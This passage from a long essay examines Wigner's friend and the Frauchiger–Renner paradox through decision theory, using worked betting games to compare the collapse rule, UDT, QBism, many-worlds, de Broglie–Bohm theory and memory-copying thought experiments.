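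Testing for |plus⟩ doesn't change a laboratory that is already in that state, so Wigner and his friend can repeat the steps as often as they like. When Wigner eventually opens the laboratory, the friend remembers one definite result and can compare her predictions, which are "1/2" on every line, with the recorded results, which are all "+". After 20 rounds, the probability of such a run according to her predictions is less than one in a million. She doesn't have to trust Wigner, because a machine that she programmed beforehand can do his job. She can even stay inside and have the machine send her each result.

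The gap grows if she measures something with more possible results. With d equally likely results, the collapse rule gives "+" a probability of 1/d, while unitary evolution still gives it a probability of 1. If d is 1,000, a friend who relies on the collapse rule will value a ticket paying $100 on "+" at 10 cents. She will therefore be willing to sell one for $1, and she will lose $99 every time she does.

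Baumann and Brukner propose that the friend keep two states. After seeing "up", she uses |up⟩ to predict measurements of the spin alone and |plus⟩ to predict measurements of the whole laboratory. A new result changes only the first state. She can know the second because Wigner can tell her beforehand, without disturbing anything, how he prepared the laboratory and how it will evolve.

They also describe a single rule that does both jobs. It treats every measurement as a unitary process that writes its result in a register, and uses the Born rule to find the joint probability of the registers' contents. Here the joint probability of "up" and "+" is 1/2, and the probability of "up" is also 1/2, so the probability of "+" given "up" is 1. For a series of measurements on the same system, this rule agrees with the collapse rule.

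*Non-Absoluteness, Tracking, and Intersubjectivity in Perspectival Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026) also concludes that the friend should set aside what she saw, though it concedes that this may seem odd. She isn't ignoring evidence in any ordinary sense. If "+" was certain before she looked, no result she sees can make it less than certain by the usual rules of probability. If she lowers her probability for "+" from 1 to 1/2 after seeing "up", she has done something other than conditioning on "up". The collapse rule and updating are easy to confuse because they usually give the same answer, but here they give different ones.

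All of this assumes that the friend evolves unitarily. Nobody has run the experiment, and if measurements cause a physical collapse, her original prediction of 1/2 is correct.

### Who predicts better?

Del Santo, Manzano and Brukner (2025), in *Wigner's friend scenarios*, describe a game that either Wigner or his friend can win, even though the protocol makes it look as if Wigner simply knows more than she does. They borrow the term "bubble" from Cavalcanti and say that two observers are in the same bubble if the same results are in principle available to both in a form that anyone could copy. Wigner and his friend are in different bubbles even if they chat about films or the weather, as long as their messages don't depend on what she saw.

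After the friend has measured the spin, either she measures it again or Wigner measures the laboratory, chosen at random. Both players give their predictions to a referee in the bubble where that measurement will take place. Over many runs, the referee rewards the player whose predictions fit the results.

| Next measurement | Friend predicts | Wigner predicts | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The spin again, from inside | The result in her memory, for certain | Up or down, 50% each | The result in her memory |
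| The whole laboratory, from outside | "+" with probability 1/2 | "+" for certain | "+" |

Each player does better in their own bubble. But the friend can learn Wigner's state and use it to match his prediction for the second measurement. Wigner can't match hers for the first, because he would need to know her result, and sending it to him would destroy the superposition that his other prediction relies on. So the friend, who is inside the system, is in the better position, provided she knows which state to use for which bet.

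The two players' predictions get closer as more information about the friend's result leaks out, so it takes more runs to tell whose are better. The predictions agree when the leak is complete. García Díaz, Brandenburger and Scarpa (2026) prove a more general result in *The quantum agreement theorem*. Observers who fully know each other's probabilities must agree if the quantities are compatible. If the quantities are incompatible, the observers can keep disagreeing, but recording the results classically restores agreement.

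One might object that the friend shouldn't predict a measurement that includes her. *Agreement and Compatibility in Wigner's Friend Paradox* (2026) points out that letting her measure herself isn't strictly permitted, because quantum theory requires a boundary between the measurer and what is measured. Breuer's theorem also implies that she can't measure all her own correlations with the spin. Del Santo and colleagues avoid the difficulty by adding a blank memory outside the friend. Before the measurement, Wigner or a machine swaps the contents of her memory with those of the blank one. The record entangled with the spin is then outside her, so someone can measure it without measuring her.

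The drawback is that she forgets what she saw. If that makes her a different person, she might deny having made the prediction that lost her the game. Del Santo and colleagues reply that people often forget things and accept good evidence of what they did, such as a signed note. They ask whether you would refuse to play for a million coins because you might lose the memory of one bit, and few people would. But if she had planned to act differently after "up" and "down", she can no longer carry out that plan.

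### The Frauchiger–Renner argument

In Baumann and Brukner's protocol, one can blame the friend's mistake on the unusual measurement she undergoes. Frauchiger and Renner's *Quantum theory cannot consistently describe the use of itself* (2018) describes a setup in which someone whom no one measures reaches a contradiction.

Alice and Bob each work in a sealed laboratory and record either 0 or 1. Alice measures a quantum coin and sends Bob a spin that she has prepared according to the result, which he measures. If both laboratories evolve unitarily, their joint state is then

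(|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩)/√3

where the first digit is Alice's record and the second is Bob's. Next, Ursula measures Alice's laboratory from outside, and after that Wigner measures Bob's. Each of them gets the result "plus", which corresponds to the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, or "minus", which corresponds to (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2.

The four agents reason by three rules, which Bub (2020), in *Understanding the Frauchiger-Renner Argument*, sets out in detail:

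- **Rule Q:** If quantum theory gives a result probability 1, an agent can be certain of it. An agent can also be certain of a result that it has observed.
- **Rule C:** If an agent is certain that another agent who follows the same rules is certain of something, it can be certain of that too.
- **Rule S:** An agent can't be certain that a result is x and also certain that it isn't.

Suppose Ursula gets minus. The agents can then reason as follows:

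1. Ursula sorts the terms of the state by Bob's record, which gives (|0⟩ + |1⟩)|0⟩ + |0⟩|1⟩, leaving out the factor of 1/√3. If Bob had recorded 0, Alice's laboratory would have been in the plus state and Ursula couldn't have got minus. So she is certain that Bob recorded 1.
2. The state contains no |11⟩ term, so Bob, having recorded 1, was certain that Alice recorded 0.
3. The terms in which Alice recorded 0 put Bob's laboratory in the state |0⟩ + |1⟩, so Alice was certain that Wigner would get plus.
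4. By rule C, Bob adopted Alice's certainty and Ursula adopts Bob's. Wigner sees Ursula's result and adopts hers, so he is certain that he will get plus.

But the Born rule allows both Ursula and Wigner to get minus. The amplitude for this is

(1/√3) × (1/2) × (1 − 1 − 1) = −1/√12

and squaring it gives a probability of 1/12. So about once in twelve runs, Wigner gets minus after becoming certain that he would get plus, and rule S forbids this.

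Frauchiger and Renner proved that no theory that can describe this experiment is compatible with all three rules. Bub corrects the common misreading that they secretly assume collapse for people inside a laboratory but not for people outside. The agents can be quantum computers whose reasoning is a unitary process like any other. Such a computer can be in a superposition of being certain that Wigner will get plus and having reached no conclusion.

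According to Brukner's *A No-Go Theorem for Observer-Independent Facts*, an early version of Frauchiger and Renner's argument reached a narrower conclusion, that theories with only one outcome per measurement can't be self-consistent. De Broglie–Bohm theory is a counterexample, because it has one outcome per measurement and reproduces the predictions of quantum mechanics.

The LessWrong post cited this theorem against causal decision theory, but none of the three rules involves acts, utilities or causes. An agent that follows FDT or UDT and forms its beliefs by these rules will contradict itself just as a causal theorist would.

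### What should Alice and the friend believe?

If collapse is a physical event in large systems, as collapse theories hold, the friend should trust the collapse rule. Her laboratory never enters the state |plus⟩, so "+" has a probability of 1/2. In the Frauchiger–Renner experiment, collapse leaves the two records as 00, 01 or 10 with equal probability. Ursula and Wigner each get minus half the time, independently, so they both get minus in a quarter of all runs. Ursula's first inference is wrong, and there is no contradiction. An experiment would show the difference between this 1/4 and the 1/12 predicted without collapse.

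Baumann and Brukner consider objective collapse the most radical response, because it requires new physics. It also gives the friend something new to find out about herself, namely whether her own state collapses. In the usual proposals, collapse becomes significant only in large systems, so a friend running on a small quantum computer might evolve unitarily while a human friend did not.

On the **many-worlds** view, both results occur, in different branches of the quantum state, and a copy of the friend sees each. She should predict "+" with certainty. She can tell from her record which branch she is in, but it would be a mistake to predict from that branch alone, because Wigner's measurement acts on all the branches together. Alice makes the same mistake if she sees 0 and becomes certain that Wigner will get plus, since Ursula's measurement will recombine her branch with the one in which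 she saw 1.

In de Broglie–Bohm theory, particles always have definite positions and the quantum state guides their motion. There is only one world and Alice sees one result, but she still can't ignore the rest of the state. *How Quantum Mechanics can consistently describe the use of itself* (Lazarovici and Hubert, 2018) calculates each step. Ursula gets minus with probability 1/6, and her measurement leaves Bob's laboratory in the state |1⟩ instead of the plus state that Alice expected. Wigner then gets plus or minus with equal probability, so he and Ursula both get minus with probability 1/12. In the runs where they do, Alice initially recorded 0, so her certainty about Wigner's result was mistaken. Ursula's measurement can also change Alice's record and even her memory.

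Lazarovici and Hubert say the error is using collapse inconsistently. Alice's inference assumes that her observation reduces the state, while Ursula's assumes that it doesn't. They add that if a theory's predictions are consistent, agents who derive inconsistent predictions from it can't all be applying it correctly. That is true, but they find the error by calculating with the state of the whole experiment. An agent inside the world usually knows only part of that state, and needs to know when its partial description is good enough.

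### When to stop trusting the collapse rule

*Quantum mechanical rules for observed observers and the consistency of quantum theory* (Polychronakos, 2024) gives a rule for agents inside the system being measured. They can't use state collapse to predict what will happen after someone measures them in a superposition of different memories. Polychronakos calls this kind of measurement a "cat" measurement, after Schrödinger's cat.

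In Polychronakos's simplest example, the friend sees "up" and expects to see "up" again if nobody touches the spin. Someone then tests whether her memory alone is in the state |saw "up"⟩ + |saw "down"⟩. When she measures the spin again, the result contradicts her memory half the time. She may be sure, correctly, that nothing has disturbed the spin, but the test disturbed the correlation between her memory and the spin. Polychronakos argues that she would feel nothing during a clean test of this kind, because she is never in a state of confusion.

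He therefore adds to rules Q and C the condition that nobody will make a cat measurement on the agents concerned before the predicted result comes in. Alice can't be certain about Wigner's result because Ursula will measure her first, and Bob can't adopt Alice's prediction because Wigner's measurement is a cat measurement on Bob. This breaks the chain of reasoning, so the contradiction no longer follows.

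Polychronakos thinks that an observer usually can't save her predictions by correcting them, because she would need to know the exact initial state and the exact measurement ahead. Baumann and Brukner's friend can correct hers because she knows both. An observer with partial information can sometimes put a limit on the probability of a result. If the friend knows only that someone will test her memory for the same superposition the spin started in, she can work out that her next result has less than a 2/3 chance of being the opposite of her first. If she knows nothing about the initial state or the measurement, that chance could be anything from 0 to 1.

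Del Rio and Renner (2024) objected in the same journal, in their *Reply to* Polychronakos. They begin with a weaker restriction, suggested by Scott Aaronson's remark that it's hard to think "when someone Hadamards your brain". (A Hadamard operation turns a definite state such as |0⟩ into a superposition.) They agree that no one should rely on conclusions an agent reaches after such treatment. But in their experiment, all the agents state their conclusions before anyone measures them.

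They also argue that Polychronakos's condition is ambiguous. If it covers only the exact measurements in the Frauchiger–Renner experiment, slightly rotated measurements will bring the contradiction back. If it covers every measurement of an agent's memory, it rules out all reasoning, since every physical memory eventually interacts with its surroundings. Polychronakos's calculation partly resolves this, because the chance of a surprising result falls smoothly to zero as the measurement gets closer to simply asking the friend what she saw. But a condition on when an agent may be *certain* can't weaken gradually in the same way, so an agent would do better to use probabilities.

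In Del Rio and Renner's next objection, Bob sends Alice a prediction, Alice checks it, and then someone makes a cat measurement on Bob. If that later measurement could spoil the prediction, it would send a signal into the past. But Polychronakos's condition applies only to measurements made before the predicted result comes in, so it does not cover this case. The objection is stronger if someone measures Bob after he sends his prediction but before Alice checks it. The condition then forbids her from relying on the prediction, although Polychronakos himself says that a third party could safely do so.

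Their last objection matters most for embedded agents. People use rule C whenever they accept a conclusion without knowing all the evidence for it. An agent that knew the whole set-up could instead simulate the others as quantum systems, but the memory this requires grows exponentially with the number of agents. Del Rio and Renner ask for rules that an agent can apply using only the information physically available to it and the resources it has. They mention Renes's 2021 proposal among several that restrict rules Q and C, and think the same objections probably apply.

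They see more promise in a framework by Vilasini and Woods, in which agents must state what they treat as quantum and what they treat as classical. Alice's certainty about Wigner's result depends on treating her own record as classical, while Ursula's certainty about Bob's record depends on treating Alice as a quantum system. Once each statement includes its assumption, agents can no longer chain them together. Alice may still say that, if her record is treated as classical, Wigner will get plus. To decide how to bet, she can follow Baumann and Brukner's advice and use the description that treats as quantum everything the coming measurement will act on.

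Steane (2025), in *The Extended Wigner's Friend, Many- and Single-Worlds and Reasoning from Observation*, suggests that the friend can safely use the collapse rule if her observation leaves a permanent record, because no later observation will then conflict with the rule. A permanent record is a physical trace, perhaps in some escaped thermal radiation, that never again combines with the rest of the system to affect anything. Without one, someone may erase every sign of what she saw, and she has to allow for this. On seeing 0, Alice should conclude that Wigner will get plus if a record of her result survives, but that he may get minus if Ursula erases it.

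An agent that has agreed to the protocol and knows what will happen to it can follow this advice. The advice is harder to follow for an agent that doesn't know, because whether a record is permanent depends on the entire future. Steane compares this to the horizon of a black hole, whose exact position also depends on what happens later. Physicists still use the concept of a horizon, and almost every ordinary observation leaves traces that no one could ever gather up to erase the record.

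### QBism: the friend can't measure herself

QBists hold that quantum states express an agent's personal degrees of belief, and that quantum theory is meant to help the agent make better decisions. DeBrota and colleagues define a measurement as an action an agent takes on the world outside itself. This definition excludes measuring oneself, directly or indirectly.

Their reason for this resembles Levi's argument that deliberation crowds out prediction. If the friend assigned herself the state |saw "up"⟩, she would commit herself to a probability for how she will answer when Wigner asks what she saw. But she chooses how to answer. She can say "up", say "down" or do something else, so a state that predicts her answer is no basis for deciding what to do.

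According to DeBrota and colleagues, Baumann and Brukner's friend makes her mistake before she applies any rule, by including herself in the system. She should treat Wigner, his sheet of paper and the laboratory equipment as the system, and looking at the paper as her measurement. The thought experiment doesn't determine what probability she should give to finding "+" there. That depends on her prior beliefs about Wigner and everything else around her, and after a few runs she will normally learn to expect "+". QBists reject rule C as a general requirement, so in the Frauchiger–Renner experiment Bob may treat Alice's certainty as information, but he doesn't have to be certain himself.

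This answer is coherent, and QBism is the closest of these approaches to decision theory. But it is less helpful to an agent that wants to know what to expect on the first run. Modeling Wigner from inside would also be enormously complex, although DeBrota and colleagues reply that it would be no more complex than Wigner's modeling of the friend.

QBism is also hard to combine with UDT. DeBrota and colleagues' definition of an agent is broad enough to include dogs and artificial life but excludes a program that deterministically picks its actions from a table. A computer that follows UDT by working out a policy once and then looking up each action is close to such a program. FDT and UDT also require an agent to reason about every instance of its own procedure, but a QBist can apply quantum theory only to the other instances, not to the one making the decision.

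### Do the friend's results exist for everyone?

So far, the friend and Wigner have disagreed about probabilities. A theorem that Kok-Wei Bong and colleagues published in 2020 raises doubts about whether there is a single set of results for them to disagree about. Two friends in distant laboratories each measure one of a pair of entangled particles. Outside each laboratory, another observer chooses either to open the door and ask for the result, or to make a different measurement that can erase it. The theorem uses three assumptions, which Bong and colleagues together call Local Friendliness:

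- Every result that anyone observes is a single fact that holds for everyone.
- The outside observers' choices don't depend on any relevant earlier facts.
- Neither choice influences what happens in the distant laboratory.

These assumptions limit how strongly the outside observers' results can be correlated. If the friends evolve unitarily, quantum mechanics predicts correlations above that limit. The theorem's assumptions are weaker than those of Bell's theorem because they don't require hidden local facts to fix the chances of each result.

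Each approach gives up a different assumption. Collapse theorists deny that the friends evolve unitarily. In de Broglie–Bohm theory, a choice of measurement can influence distant results. Many-worlds theorists and QBists deny that the friends' results are single facts for everyone. *Wigner's Frame* (2025) describes another possibility, that quantum mechanics correctly predicts whatever an individual observer can see but needn't apply to pairs of results that nobody can ever compare.

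This affects how to set up a decision problem. An expected utility calculation normally covers a list of possible worlds, and in each one every observer has seen one particular result. Anyone who gives up the assumption of single facts and keeps the others can't list worlds that include every observer's result at once. They can list the results available in one observer's bubble, but then they need to say whose bubble a decision should be based on.

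### How close are real experiments?

In a small version of these experiments, Bong and colleagues found that photons violated their inequalities, but a photon's path stood in for each friend. Steane says that several quantum computing laboratories could run the Frauchiger–Renner sequence on a few simple quantum systems, and that nobody disputes that minus would come up twice with probability 1/12. Most people wouldn't count a photon's path as an observer, so these tests don't show what happens to an observer.

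Testing for |plus⟩ is extremely difficult with a large friend, because Wigner needs to control every physical difference between a friend who saw "up" and one who saw "down", including the positions of the air molecules she breathed on. Lazarovici and Hubert compare this to violating the second law of thermodynamics. Steane considers a 4-kilogram cat in a superposition of two positions 10 centimeters apart for one second. To see interference between the two positions, experimenters would have to know or control the local acceleration due to gravity to within about 10⁻³³ meters per second squared. Air is even more sensitive. If a single hydrogen atom on the other side of the Milky Way moved by a nanometer, the change in its gravity would substantially alter the motion of the gas molecules in about ten nanoseconds.

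Steane therefore objects to calling these obstacles merely technical. Physicists have no agreed theory of how gravity behaves in such superpositions, and it isn't known whether any device could make the measurements. Polychronakos adds that we should hope such measurements are impossible or extremely rare, because otherwise we could never rely on quantum predictions based on what we have seen.

A program on a quantum computer, as Deutsch proposed, is a more realistic candidate for the friend. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) suggests that an artificially intelligent program on a future machine might be a reasonable observer, even if an experiment with a human is infeasible. The program's memory could be small and well isolated, and an operator could run the measurement backward to restore the initial state.

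If such a program predicted "+" with probability 1/2 and then got "+" every time, that would be strong evidence that it evolved unitarily. But Steane points out that the conclusions it announced would depend on its programming. Its designers could have it reason like Alice and contradict itself, or have it account for the erasure of its records and avoid the contradiction. If they trained it instead, it would adopt whichever way of reasoning best met the training goals. Steane also doubts that the experiment would settle how many outcomes a measurement has. Someone who believes in one world can say that the program never made a measurement, because it left no permanent record.

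## Does choosing a policy in advance resolve the cases of measured observers?

Baumann and Brukner's friend can predict the outside test correctly if she knows which quantum state to use. But in their protocol she writes "1/2" whatever she saw, so nothing she decides affects the test. The following game, an illustration and not a published result, changes the protocol slightly so that her decision affects the test.

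### A record or a blank note

The friend measures a spin that is equally likely to come out up or down. She must then pass one note out of her laboratory. Someone outside pays the laboratory $2 for the note if it states the result she saw, and nothing if it is blank. Wigner then tests whether the spin and her memory together are in the state |plus⟩, and pays the laboratory $10 if he gets "+". The friend knows the rules and wants the laboratory to earn as much as possible on average. Assume for now that the laboratory evolves unitarily, that nothing but the note leaves it, and that the timing of the note does not depend on what she saw.

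Suppose she leaves the note blank whatever she sees. The state is then

(|up⟩|saw "up"⟩ + |down⟩|saw "down"⟩)|blank⟩/√2

The note is the same in both terms, so the laboratory is still in the state |plus⟩. Wigner is certain to get "+", and the laboratory earns $10.

If she always writes down the result, the state is

(|up⟩|saw "up"⟩|note "up"⟩ + |down⟩|saw "down"⟩|note "down"⟩)/√2

Now the note distinguishes the two terms. A test on the laboratory alone therefore gives the same results as if the laboratory were in one term or the other with equal probability. Each term passes the test half the time, so "+" has probability 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2. The laboratory earns $2 + $5 = $7 on average.

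She could also write the result only after "up". The note would still distinguish the two results, because a blank one would mean "down", so "+" would again have a probability of 1/2. But she would collect the $2 only half the time, so her average would be $1 + $5 = $6.

| After "up" | After "down" | Average fee | Chance of "+" | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Blank | $0 | 1 | $10 |
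| Record | Record | $2 | 1/2 | $7 |
| Record | Blank | $1 | 1/2 | $6 |
| Blank | Record | $1 | 1/2 | $6 |

A friend who applies the collapse rule reasons differently. Once she has seen "up", she gives "+" a probability of 1/2 whichever note she sends, so the record is worth $7 to her and the blank note $5. She reasons the same way after "down" and therefore always sends the record.

This costs the laboratory $3 a round, and she may never find out, just as the agent who always goes left has never learned what lies to the right. She expects an average of $7 a round, and the laboratory earns that amount because sending the record makes the collapse rule's prediction come true.

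Her best action after "up" depends on what she would do after "down". If she would leave the note blank after "down", leaving it blank after "up" raises the average from $6 to $10. If she would write the result after "down", writing it after "up" raises the average from $6 to $7. A rule that sets one output at a time can therefore get stuck at $7, which is the same fault Dai found in the case of two copies in separate rooms. An agent that follows UDT1.1 compares all four policies and leaves the note blank after either result.

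The calculation also does not depend on whether her result is a fact for everyone. The relevant bubble in this game is the one where the laboratory gets paid. The calculation uses only the note and the outcome of Wigner's test, which are both records outside the laboratory and have ordinary joint probabilities.

However, we can't treat "up" and "down" as two separate worlds and average over them. DeBrota and colleagues discuss the same difficulty in the double-slit experiment, where a particle passes through a screen with two slits and lands on a second screen. If someone checks which slit it goes through, its chance of landing at a given spot is the weighted average of its chances of landing there through each slit. If nobody checks, that formula no longer follows from probability theory alone. A written note has the same effect as a check. To apply UDT here, we have to treat the whole laboratory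 as a single world with a quantum state, and take U to be the average payoff that the state gives under each policy.

### How much of this is due to UDT?

UDT deserves less credit for the $10 than it might seem. If the friend updates on seeing "up" but keeps a second, uncollapsed state for the whole laboratory, as Baumann and Brukner advise, she can work out what the laboratory will earn on average, given that she saw "up".

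| | Would send the record after "down" | Would send a blank after "down" |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the record after "up" | $7 | $7 |
| Sends a blank after "up" | $5 | $10 |

If p is her probability that she would have sent a blank after "down", a blank note is now worth $5 + $5 × p, which is more than $7 when p is above 40%. The game is symmetric between the two results, so she has good reason to expect that she would act the same way after both. She then compares $7 with $10 and leaves the note blank. To reason this way, she only has to stop applying the collapse rule to her own laboratory. She can still refuse to pay Omega in counterfactual mugging, take both transparent boxes and avoid the bomb.

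A causal decision theorist can also earn the $10 by rigging the laboratory beforehand so that only blank notes can leave it. If she waits until she has seen the result, she may think she can't influence what she would have done after "down". Two policies are then stable, sending the record after either result or sending a blank after either result, and her expectations determine which she follows. UDT picks the better policy without relying on those expectations.

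With different prices, updating and UDT do recommend different actions. Suppose the outsider pays $6 for a note that reads "up" and nothing for any other note, and the friend would leave the note blank after seeing "down". After seeing "up", she expects $6 + $5 = $11 from writing the result and $10 from leaving the note blank, so if she updates, she writes it. The laboratory then averages $11 when she sees "up" and $5 when she sees "down", or $8 overall. A friend who follows UDT leaves the note blank in both cases and earns $10.

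This is counterfactual mugging without a predictor. The friend gives up $1 after "up" so that the laboratory can gain $5 after "down", and interference plays the role of Omega's prediction. Anyone who thinks it is irrational to pay Omega can raise the same objection here, but it is a little weaker because it is hard to say who has lost the dollar. If the friend writes "up" and Wigner then tests the laboratory, her memory is left in an equal superposition of "up" and "down", whatever the outcome of his test. When someone opens the door, half the time she will remember "down" even though her note reads "up".

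### Thinking that is undone and run again

A comment on the LessWrong post *decission theory and quantum self measurement* recommends an essay about agents in this position, Aaronson's *It's hard to think when someone Hadamards your brain* (2018). Aaronson traces the Frauchiger–Renner argument to a paradox that the physicist Lucien Hardy published in 1992.

Hardy's paradox uses the same state, (|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩)/√3, but the digits describe two particles instead of two people's records. Two experimenters each test one particle for plus or minus, and both get minus with probability 1/12. This is paradoxical because, with no |11⟩ term, it seems that at least one particle must be in the state |0⟩, which would put the other in the plus state and rule out two minus results. The mistake is to reason about which particle is in the state |0⟩ when nobody measures that.

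Frauchiger and Renner replace the particles with Alice and Bob, who each record a 0 or a 1, so the argument no longer seems to rely on measurements that nobody made. Aaronson thinks it still does. Like Polychronakos, he rejects the inference that Wigner will get plus if Alice recorded 0, because Ursula's measurement will scramble Alice's brain first.

*The Frauchiger-Renner Paradox is a Sleeping Beauty Problem* (Gidney, 2019) describes how such a measurement could work if Alice is a program on a quantum computer. The operator runs her program backward until only the original particle carries the result, measures the particle, and runs the program forward again. Running it backward erases all of Alice's deductions. She then makes them again, starting from a particle that the measurement has disturbed, and can't tell this run from the first.

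Gidney offers a version without quantum mechanics. Annette will wake Alice with an apple hidden under the bed, put her back to sleep, erase her memory, and wake her again with an orange there instead. Annette tells Alice this plan in advance, and Alice has to guess the fruit each time she wakes. If she always reasons that this is her first awakening, she is right once and wrong once.

A policy gives only one response to the input "I have just woken up", and UDT counts what that response earns on both occasions. If a correct guess pays $3 for the apple and $1 for the orange, Alice should say "apple" both times and earn $3. She doesn't need a view about which awakening this is. She will still be wrong once, as she would under any policy that always gives the same answer.

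The same approach tells Alice how to bet in the Frauchiger–Renner experiment. Suppose that whenever she remembers recording 0, she can buy a ticket that pays $1 if Wigner gets plus. What she should pay depends on where the sale leaves a trace:

- **The sale leaves a record outside before Ursula's measurement.** The ticket is worth the full dollar, in line with Steane's advice about permanent records. Ursula and Wigner still both get minus in one run out of twelve, but only when Alice recorded 1 and bought nothing.
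- **The sale stays inside the laboratory.** Ursula's measurement undoes it, and only a purchase in the second run lasts. By then, Alice's memory of a 0 has no bearing on Bob's laboratory. Wigner gets minus in a sixth of all runs, so the ticket is worth about 83 cents.

In the second case, Alice's policy should be to pay up to 83 cents whenever she remembers a 0. The purchase in the first run doesn't matter, because nothing remains of it.

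Gidney's story doesn't capture the whole paradox. Rewinding the program is only one way to perform the measurement, and Gidney chose it because it makes the argument easy. Alice also makes a mistake in the first run, because she is already forecasting a result that comes after Ursula's measurement, whereas in the story with the fruit her first guess is correct.

### Copying people without quantum mechanics

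If undoing and rerunning an observer's thoughts causes much of the trouble, other interventions on observers might cause similar trouble. In *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024; final version in *Quantum*, June 2026), Jones and Müller argue that they do. In their first thought experiment, a machine makes two identical copies of a woman called Freya. One wakes in a blue room and the other in a green one. The machine then erases their memories of the rooms and merges the copies back into one person.

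Before the experiment, Freya may wonder which color she will see. Classical physics fully describes both rooms and both copies, but it doesn't give her a probability of seeing green. Any probability she chose would fit everything that outside observers could measure. Repeating the copying doesn't provide a probability either. If the machine copied every existing Freya in each of ten rounds, and they all kept their memories, there would be 1,024 Freyas at the end. Of these, 252 would have seen each color five times and one would have seen only green. Physics doesn't determine which of their records Freya should have expected.

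Jones and Müller call this problem Restriction A. For some experiments, a theory doesn't provide a joint probabilistic description of what all the agents observe, even if it describes the experiment completely. With a single agent, as in Freya's case, she can't use the theory to work out what to expect. With several agents, the theory may yield a prediction for each of them, but these predictions don't fit into one joint distribution. The original Wigner's friend story, in which Wigner only asks his friend what she saw, doesn't have this problem, but it would if Wigner could reverse her measurement and make an incompatible one.

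Their second experiment produces a conflict between two people. Freya and Wigner are asleep in the same laboratory while someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, a machine multiplies Freya into M copies, but there is only ever one Wigner. Everyone then wakes up and says how likely it is that the coin landed tails. Jones and Müller prove that three plausible principles can't all hold here:

- Someone who can't tell which of several copies she is should give each the same probability. This is the philosopher Adam Elga's principle of indifference.
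- If every copy is about to go through the same procedure independently, telling one of them which copy she is shouldn't change her predictions.
- If I am certain that someone with the same theory and the same information is nearly sure of something, I can be nearly sure of it too.

To see why, imagine a very large number of such laboratories, each starting with a copy of the same Freya and Wigner. In about half of them the coin lands heads, which produces M Freyas, and in the rest it lands tails, which leaves one. By indifference, Freya gives tails a probability of 1/(M + 1). By the second principle, this doesn't change if she learns beforehand which laboratory she is in, so it also applies to a single laboratory. If M is 99, she is 99% sure of heads and Wigner is only 50% sure. The third principle rules out this disagreement, since they have the same information about the same coin.

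The analogy has limits. Jones and Müller don't claim that copying can reproduce the statistics of the quantum experiments, and they cite a result by Hausmann and colleagues that paradoxes like Frauchiger and Renner's can't arise in one well-known classical toy theory. They also disagree with the physicist Adrian Kent, who thinks that each copy's experience can be an absolute fact and that the theorem of Bong and colleagues needs an extra assumption to exclude copying. Jones and Müller reply that a fact one has to assign to a particular copy is not absolute in the relevant sense.

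Copying has a practical advantage for anyone who wants to try such an experiment. Jones and Müller cite an estimate that a program with human-level abilities, run on a quantum computer, would take centuries to have a thought that takes a person one second. They expect that copying and merging such a program on an ordinary computer would slow it down by a factor of not much more than 100.

### Does UDT avoid Restriction A?

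Jones and Müller's second experiment is based on the original Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the experimenters wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. "Halfers" think that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/2, since she has learned nothing new. "Thirders" say 1/3, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads.

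An agent that follows UDT can decide how to bet without settling what probability Beauty should assign to tails when she wakes. It evaluates each policy using a probability of 1/2 for heads and 1/2 for tails. Suppose that at each awakening Beauty can pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the coin landed tails. If she always buys, she loses 60 cents after heads and gains 80 cents after tails, because she then buys two tickets. She gains 10 cents on average, so she should buy. If the experimenters honor only one ticket per experiment, and charge her only for that one, she loses 10 cents on average and should refuse.

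The second experiment works similarly. Let M be 2, and suppose everyone can buy a ticket for 66 cents that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. Wigner loses 16 cents on average by buying. If Freya wants to maximize her copies' total money, a policy of buying yields an average of 1/2 × 2 × $0.34 − 1/2 × $0.66 = $0.01. If she cares about her copies' average wealth in each outcome, it yields 1/2 × $0.34 − 1/2 × $0.66 = −$0.16. Freya and Wigner can therefore agree about the coin and use one joint distribution, and they disagree about buying the ticket only if Freya counts the extra copy's winnings.

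UDT avoids Restriction A to the extent that it doesn't need a probability for "I am in the laboratory where the coin landed heads". But the dispute then becomes one about what the agent values. This is easy to settle for Beauty, since all her money ends up in one purse, but not for Freya. Suppose an unpleasant noise will play in the blue room, and she can pay $1 to move it to the green one. She shouldn't pay if she cares equally about both copies, but perhaps she should if she cares much more about the copy in the blue room. Physics doesn't determine how she should weigh them, and UDT can be applied with any weights.

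Sometimes the weights hardly matter. A Boltzmann brain is a chance arrangement of particles that briefly has exactly the memories of some person. In a large enough universe, Boltzmann brains with Freya's memories might vastly outnumber the Freya who lives on Earth. By indifference, she should expect her surroundings to dissolve into thermal noise. Jones and Müller describe another rule, proposed by Müller, that gives more weight to future experiences that are easy to compress given her memories. Under that rule, she should expect life to go on as usual.

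If she is deciding whether to plant a tree, she doesn't have to choose between these rules. The Boltzmann brains disappear before they can plant anything, so they add the same amount to every policy's value and cancel out, like the irrelevant drawing orders in Dai's urn. Under UDT, she should act as though she lives on Earth, provided she cares at all about what happens there. But if she cares about what each copy experiences over the next second, the number of copies and their weights matter again.

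McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, disagree about whether the missing probabilities are a matter of fact. Müller defends a view on which a person at a given moment is an abstract pattern that isn't located in any world. Each pattern has objective chances of being followed by others, although nobody else can check them. If he is right, Freya's weights could be wrong and not just unusual. His view would also undercut the way UDT evaluates policies, which starts with worlds and looks for the agent inside them. McQueen, a realist about the external world, objects to the view as a whole. Its current mathematical version also assumes that an agent never forgets anything, but measured observers such as Baumann and Brukner's friend, Gidney's Alice and the merged Freya can all lose memories.

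### What the policy takes for granted

One can object that the $10 value of a blank note came from a calculation that assumed the Born rule and unitary evolution, and that UDT was used only to compare the results.

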